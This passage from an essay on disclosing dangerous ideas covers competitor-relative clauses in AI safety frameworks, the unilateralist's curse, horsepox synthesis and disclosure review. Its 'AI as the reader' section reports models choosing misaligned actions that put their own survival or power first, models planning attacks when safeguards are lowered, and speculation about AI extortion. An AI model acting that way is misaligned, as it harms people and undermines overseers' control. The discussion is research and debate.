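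Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They examined the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Of the 13 organisations that had published one by October 2025, at least six referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Four of them had the following provisions.

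| Developer | Provision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would be small |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards in the same situation, if this does not meaningfully raise overall risk, it announces the change and it stays more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust its security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
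| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if an attack would not happen without that particular model |

Microsoft and Amazon also compared their models with tools already available, which could include other companies' models.

The table shows that such clauses were common in late 2025, but the current wording may differ because companies often revise these documents. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a later version than the one in the table. The OpenAI provision comes from the section on marginal risk in the *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

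The clauses apply the argument that attackers would have it anyway to models instead of ideas. The argument has some force, since a company's safeguards protect people less if an attacker can easily use an equally capable model without them. But Williams and colleagues point out that it holds only if the attacker knows about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. An unimaginative attacker may use the most famous model. If its developer has lowered the safeguards because an obscure competitor had weaker ones, the attacker gets help he would not otherwise have found.

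Meta's test has another problem. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and an attacker could use either. The attack would still happen if only one of the models were missing, so neither counts as critical. Yet the attack would not happen if neither company released its model.

Evaluators could compare every model with the state of the world on a fixed date instead of with current conditions. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says this gives consistent and clear benchmarks but suggests it could handicap development. A company can reasonably use current conditions to judge what one release adds, but somebody also has to track the total added since a fixed date, or nobody will notice the accumulated risk.

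Writers and developers can also use each other's work to justify their own. A writer publishes an idea because any chatbot would suggest it. A developer then compares its model with an internet search, which now finds the article, and concludes that the model adds nothing. Each may be right about what is available at that moment, but neither counts the danger they have jointly added.

### AI as the reader

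An AI system might also learn dangerous ideas from human writing and act on them itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing evidence that leading models can plan and conduct attacks in pursuit of broader goals, especially when people lower the models' safeguards. Some people who study s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) have a more distant worry, that discussing certain threats in public could lead a future superintelligent system to extort people by threatening to cause such suffering.

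Defenders of open discussion answer that threatening simulated minds would be a poor choice, because few political leaders would give in to save them and an ordinary threat against someone's family or career would work better. They add that a superintelligent system would think of any such threat immediately, since people have used threats of terrible suffering for thousands of years, and that it would have read the whole internet anyway. They also argue that a small closed group is unlikely to solve such a complex problem.

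An AI system far better than any human at finding strategies is unlikely to miss a simple one. The claim that attackers would think of the threat unaided is therefore much stronger for such a system than for humans, and the reply that many attackers are unimaginative hardly applies. But the fact that AI systems have read the internet doesn't support the case for open discussion, because if a system got the idea from what people wrote, their decision to write about it made a difference.

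The claim also relies on premise 4's assumption that writing is dangerous only when it supplies a missing idea. But developers train AI systems on text, and training on many accounts of AI systems extorting people could make a model more likely to do it, even if the idea was already available to it, whereas reading about extortion may leave a human criminal's character unchanged.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether writing about AI has this effect. They compared four versions of a fairly small language model. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios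 with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it put goals such as the AI's own survival or power ahead of what people wanted.

The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action, before any further training to make it helpful and safe. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios, but not like those in the second.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
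|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

So what people write about AI can affect how a model behaves. The experiment also tests premise 4 fairly directly. Every question listed the misaligned action as an option, so no version of the model had to generate the idea, but the training text still changed how often the model selected it.

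The evidence that writing about bad behaviour does harm is weaker than the headline result suggests. The extra documents raised misalignment by six points in the scenarios they covered and not at all in the others. After the usual further training for helpfulness and safety, the model trained on those documents did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. They also found that some ways of adding such text left a lasting increase in misalignment, so the order of training seems to matter.

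The six-point rise took more than seven million artificial documents, about 2,800 for each scenario. One article about a possible threat would probably have an effect far too small to measure, although a large literature might have a noticeable one. The models were also much weaker than today's best, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a superintelligent system would act.

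Developers choose what an AI model reads in training, which nobody can do with a human attacker, so they can leave a document out of training while people remain free to read it. In this experiment, adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many of the added examples described an AI system that considered the harmful action and rejected it, so a text can apparently discuss a bad idea and still make a model less likely to act on it.

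But examples of good behaviour can have bad effects in other settings. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers further trained existing models on examples of behaviour that was appropriate in its original setting. The models then carried the behaviour into settings where it was inappropriate. The share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. So neither developers nor writers who hope to set a good example for future systems can judge what a document will do to a model just by checking whether the behaviour in it is good.

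## What should someone do who cannot tell how obvious an idea is?

Someone who has thought of a dangerous idea can rarely test how obvious it is on a panel of strangers, but still has to decide whether to talk about it. Saying that someone else will publish the idea soon anyway is a tempting way to avoid the question.

### Getting in first

Defenders of open discussion improve on this excuse by arguing that the next person to publish may care less about preventing harm. They say a careful person should therefore publish first, leaving out technical detail, avoiding sensationalism and explaining how to reduce the risk. One defender adds that two of his friends separately came up with ideas much like Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI system that punishes people who did not help to create it. But friends tend to read and discuss the same things, so this is weak evidence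 of how soon a stranger would have had the idea.

Critics accept that disclosing an idea first can help, but think delay is usually better unless someone else is about to disclose it. Suppose a careful account would do 60% as much harm as a reckless one and would stop anyone from publishing the reckless one. Publishing the careful account is then better than silence only if the chance of a reckless account is above 60%. If defenders would use the delay to halve the danger, silence is better even if the reckless account is certain to appear. A speaker who knows that somebody has a paper coming out next month therefore has a much stronger reason to publish first than one who just feels that others will soon have the idea.

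Shevlane and Dafoe think each researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", without considering what others might publish. Otherwise, ten researchers with the same dangerous result could each expect one of the others to publish, conclude that their own paper would add little, and publish. All ten predictions would come true, but only because the researchers acted on them.

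Taken literally, this advice would have a researcher ignore even a paper due out next month. But a field could adopt a rule that makes an exception for disclosures already scheduled, as long as anyone claiming the exception has to show evidence. Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. That seems too strict for an idea that has been widely reported in the news, though it does guard against a long series of small additions.

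### When one mistake is enough

Even if nobody uses this excuse, a group of careful people is likely to disclose too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world, each judges independently, and any one of them can act alone. The most optimistic member then decides for everybody. If each of $N$ people has a probability $p$ of misjudging a harmful disclosure as safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

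$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If ten people decide independently and each has a 10% chance of choosing to publish an idea, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. If six of the ten had to agree before anyone published, the chance of publication would be about 1 in 7,000.

Nobody in this example is malicious, or even biased towards publishing. The problem also arises in small groups. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it. With four people, the chance that at least one of them mistakenly discloses the idea is about 50%.

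The 65% figure assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Ten scientists who trained together and read the same papers will tend to be wrong together, and if they always were, the chance would fall back to 10%. But in that case, asking the other nine for their opinion would also be pointless.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each person becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The group could try to reach agreement by talking, but they may disagree about whether to share the information at all. A person can also adjust without talking to anyone, by supposing that everyone else has judged the disclosure harmful and asking whether he would still trust his own judgement. A sensible bidder at an auction makes a similar adjustment, bidding less than his own estimate because the winner is often whoever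 overestimated most. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. If four people could act, each should go ahead only if the net benefit seems at least as large as the typical error in estimating it.

Someone making this adjustment has to guess how many others have had the idea, so he still needs some notion of how obvious it is. But here obviousness counts against disclosure. If an idea is obvious, many responsible people have probably had it already, and if none of them has published it, some may have decided that it was too dangerous. They may also have thought it too trivial to mention, so their silence is only weak evidence that the idea is dangerous.

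An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was right to tell them.

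Giving everyone a veto also makes mistakes likely. If any of ten people can block a useful warning, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 65%. A majority vote avoids both problems, but it requires the ten people to know about each other.

### Was horsepox a unilateral decision?

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the Canadian team's construction of the horsepox virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined one scientist out of 100 pursuing research that ought to be left alone. If each had a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would is 63%.

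According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), the virologist David Evans described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and Tonix, the company behind it, issued a press release the following March. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so the rejections don't prove that the editors thought the work dangerous. But an author can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it, so one willing editor is enough to get it published. The experiment's success was already public, so the editors could decide only whether to release the details.

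Asking more people beforehand might have stopped the project for a reason unrelated to security. Tonix's chief executive, Seth Lederman, said he would not have been interested in synthesising the virus if he had known he could get a natural sample. KPBS (2018) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one, and that Evans, one of Tonix's collaborators, had tracked it down in 2014. The company's main reason for the work depended on whether it could get a natural sample, and Evans could have told it about this one, although it is less clear that Tonix could have used it for a commercial vaccine.

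Still, the work is a case of the curse only if it did more harm than good, and that is disputed. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. If the benefits were real and the danger small, it was good that one team was willing to go ahead.

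### Disclosure can't be undone, and sometimes silence can't either

Publishing can be postponed but not undone, which favours waiting for anyone who expects to learn more. Suppose a disclosure is equally likely to save 1,000 lives or cause 1,000 deaths, and it will be clear in a year which it would do. Publishing now saves nobody on average. Waiting, and then publishing only if the disclosure would save lives, saves 500 on average, minus any lives lost to the delay. If there is no way to learn more, waiting gains nothing.

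The effects of silence can also become irreversible. Many security flaws in today's software exist because the programming language C lets a program read or write past the end of a list. Preventing this would have been a small change if somebody had foreseen the danger early and persuaded the designers. Now an enormous amount of software depends on the language as it is. A person who had foreseen the attacks and said nothing, to avoid giving anyone ideas, would have missed the only chance to prevent them easily.

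The person who offered this example on an internet forum couldn't think of a similar case in biotechnology, but there may be one. Laboratories keep equipment for years, so if manufacturers leave a safeguard out of one generation of DNA-making machines, it could be hard to add later.

### Rules for deciding

It is worth first checking whether knowing how obvious the idea is would change the decision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends varying the uncertain inputs to estimates of catastrophic risk to see whether the conclusion changes.

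Suppose someone thinks the chance that attackers already have an idea is somewhere between 30% and 90%. By Shapiro and Siegel's rule, he should disclose the idea if openness would cut the attackers' chance of success by 80%, and keep quiet if it would cut it by only 5%, whichever figure in that range is right. How obvious the idea is affects the decision only if the cut is between 10% and 70%. So he may do better to ask defenders what they could do about the attack than to keep guessing what attackers know.

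Another test is meant to save people from worrying about every conversation. The first criterion is the information's potency, meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. The second is its counterfactual rarity, meaning how few people have it or will soon have it anyway. Information that is both potent and rare calls for care about who hears it. If it is potent but widely known, such as the fact that nuclear weapons are possible, controlling materials is a better use of effort than controlling talk.

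This test works well for ideas that are clearly obvious or clearly rare. It is much less helpful to someone who can't tell how rare an idea is, because hindsight distorts the suggested signs of rarity, such as how counterintuitive the idea is. The cautious course is to treat such an idea as rare until somebody has checked. The test also doesn't account for the effect of an expert's endorsement.

Critics of open discussion suggest a stricter standard, under which people would avoid publishing anything dangerous that would be new to a relatively uninformed attacker, even if experts know it well. This would rule out drawing attention to a hazard buried in a scientific journal, or remarking that nobody is talking about how people could misuse some technology. It would protect against attackers who could use an idea but wouldn't find it. But almost everything in a specialised field is new to an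 uninformed person, so on its own the standard would also rule out a lot of harmless science. It makes sense only for potent ideas that such an attacker could use.

Andrew Critch, an AI risk researcher, suggested in a 2017 podcast that people should release dangerous ideas the way software companies release new features, starting with a few users. Someone with a worrying idea would tell three trusted people who reason well about extinction risks, give them a few days to think about it, and then gradually tell more people. Critch thought even a 1% chance of catastrophe justified this caution, because many people may each be taking such a chance.

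If one person has a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful idea as safe, and publishes only if an equally reliable and independent colleague agrees, the chance of a mistake falls to 1%. Close friends probably aren't that independent, so at least one of the three people he consults should be someone who often disagrees with him. He also has to accept the answer, because asking until someone approves recreates the unilateralist's curse. Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. If each person told has a 2% chance of passing the idea on, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 20 will.

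Boyd argues for voluntary restraint as a civic duty, enforced by disapproval rather than law. This avoids censorship, but it can't stop one person who disagrees from disclosing an idea. In 1992 the *Washington Post* revealed a secret bunker for the US Congress, although congressional leaders had asked it not to. The executive editor judged that the story posed no grave danger, and he may have been right, since lawmakers soon admitted that the bunker was obsolete. But whether the bunker stayed secret still depended on one newspaper's decision.

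### Six weeks' notice

In 2005 ABC News sent graduate students undercover to test security at nuclear research reactors on 25 American university campuses, and they found it lax. The investigators told the universities and the government what they had found six weeks before the broadcast, to give them time to improve security. Boyd thinks this warning meant the programme only embarrassed the universities, when it might otherwise have created an immediate danger.

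The journalists couldn't know whether any attacker had already noticed the weak security. Warning the universities before the broadcast made this question much less important, because if the universities fixed the problem in time, attackers would only learn about a weakness that no longer existed. The universities were also still under pressure to act, since the public would soon hear about any campus that had done nothing.

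This was unusually easy because there were only 25 sites, it was clear who was responsible for each, and universities can hire guards and change locks within weeks. A researcher worried about a new virus can't expect anybody to develop a vaccine in six weeks. A private warning can also fail because the people who receive it don't act, as happened at first with Lawrence Wein's milk research. In 2003 government auditors reported weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials, and four years later they found the regulator still hadn't fixed them. So anyone who gives a private warning should ask before the deadline what has changed.

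### What caution costs

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy weakens the people who practise it. Outside experts can't point out mistakes in a secret project, so those in charge tend to settle technical disputes by rank and politics. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, which spread through an organisation over time. Kantrowitz thought secrecy could work for a few years in an emergency, while people still had the habits they had learned from working openly. He thought this explained why the wartime atomic bomb project succeeded.

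Critics answer that some secretive organisations have lasted for decades without obviously getting worse. The US National Security Agency, for example, probably discovered an important code-breaking method years before academics published it. Private companies also develop products in secret, often successfully. Kantrowitz offered few examples, so the claim that secrecy does harm is better supported than the claim that the harm keeps growing. His argument also applies more to a permanent secret institution than to a researcher who withholds a single idea.

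But even one withheld idea can leave a false belief uncorrected, as with botulinum toxin H. The problem is worse for catastrophes that have never happened, because, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out, nobody can test a model of such a risk against past events. Criticism is then one of the few checks left, and an author who hides his reasoning loses most of it.

Publishing doesn't guarantee criticism, though. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems do what people intend and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie judged the papers alone, but the result suggests that a private review by two competent critics could be more useful than a publication that nobody checks.

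Caution can also slow defences. Computer security researchers routinely break into systems to learn how to fix them, and publish what they found after perhaps 90 days. Software engineers who move into biosecurity often find its secrecy strange, and even suspect that something is wrong with the field. The usual explanation for the secrecy is that biology has no equivalent of a quick software fix.

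This is a good reason not to copy the rules of computer security into biology, but it doesn't make biology safe now. Software is as secure as it is partly because people spent decades attacking it in public, and a field that is never tested this way may stay fragile while attackers' tools improve. Those who favour caution reply that defenders can make progress without publishing attacks, by working on measures that would help against many of them, such as earlier detection of outbreaks. Esvelt also suggests that companies could use one-way encryption when they screen DNA orders, which would let them check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without being able to read the list.

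Sometimes the people who need the information are too numerous to warn privately. For decades American gas companies advertised where their pipelines ran, because people who dug in the wrong place caused fatal explosions. After September 2001, many companies took the maps off their websites for fear of terrorists. Removing the maps could help only if attackers would have used them, while accidental digging was already killing people.

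Campaigners also struggle to win public support for spending on a danger that nobody will describe. Someone who wants towns to have small independent supplies of power and water, partly as protection against disasters, has to say what the disasters are. The legal scholar Laura Donohue, whom Boyd quotes, argues that governments and companies feel less pressure to fix a weakness if nobody may discuss it. Campaigners can partly avoid this problem by arguing for the defence without describing the attack. For example, they can explain why hospitals should be able to detect any new disease quickly without saying which disease would be worst. This works for general protections, but not when the only remedy is specific to one attack.

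All these drawbacks of secrecy are harder to justify if it fails anyway. In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, Schneier argues that computers aren't secure enough to protect the data researchers already hold, and that deleting technical details from papers won't work either. If he is right, withholding often only gives somebody time to work on a defence.

### Who checks a decision to withhold?

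A researcher who decides alone to keep something secret can be as mistaken as one who decides alone to publish, and nobody else may ever discover the mistake. Navaie proposes that a committee review each decision to withhold part of a study on AI safety. The committee would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. Before approving a restriction, it would have to record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether a partial release would be safe enough, how much to release, and when to reconsider.

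A public log would then list the members, the kind of material they had withheld, and the date the withholding would end. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would hear the challenge. Navaie also describes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with sensitive parts removed, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release. Jackson, Raman and colleagues likewise call for tiered disclosure and independent evaluation.

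The date for reconsidering is probably the most useful part, because it keeps a temporary precaution from becoming permanent through neglect. It would also suit someone who can't tell how obvious an idea is, since they may know more in a year. But nobody has yet shown that such committees make better decisions than individuals do, and someone without an institution would find it hard to convene one.

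The public log also suits some kinds of secret better than others. If a laboratory has announced a new AI model, readers learn little from an entry saying that it has withheld part of the test data. But when the secret is a general idea, attackers can learn where to look, and that experts were worried, from an entry that names the field and a panel of well-known experts. For such ideas, the log could record only the date, the panel's members and the date of the next review, and outsiders could appoint someone they trust to read the rest.
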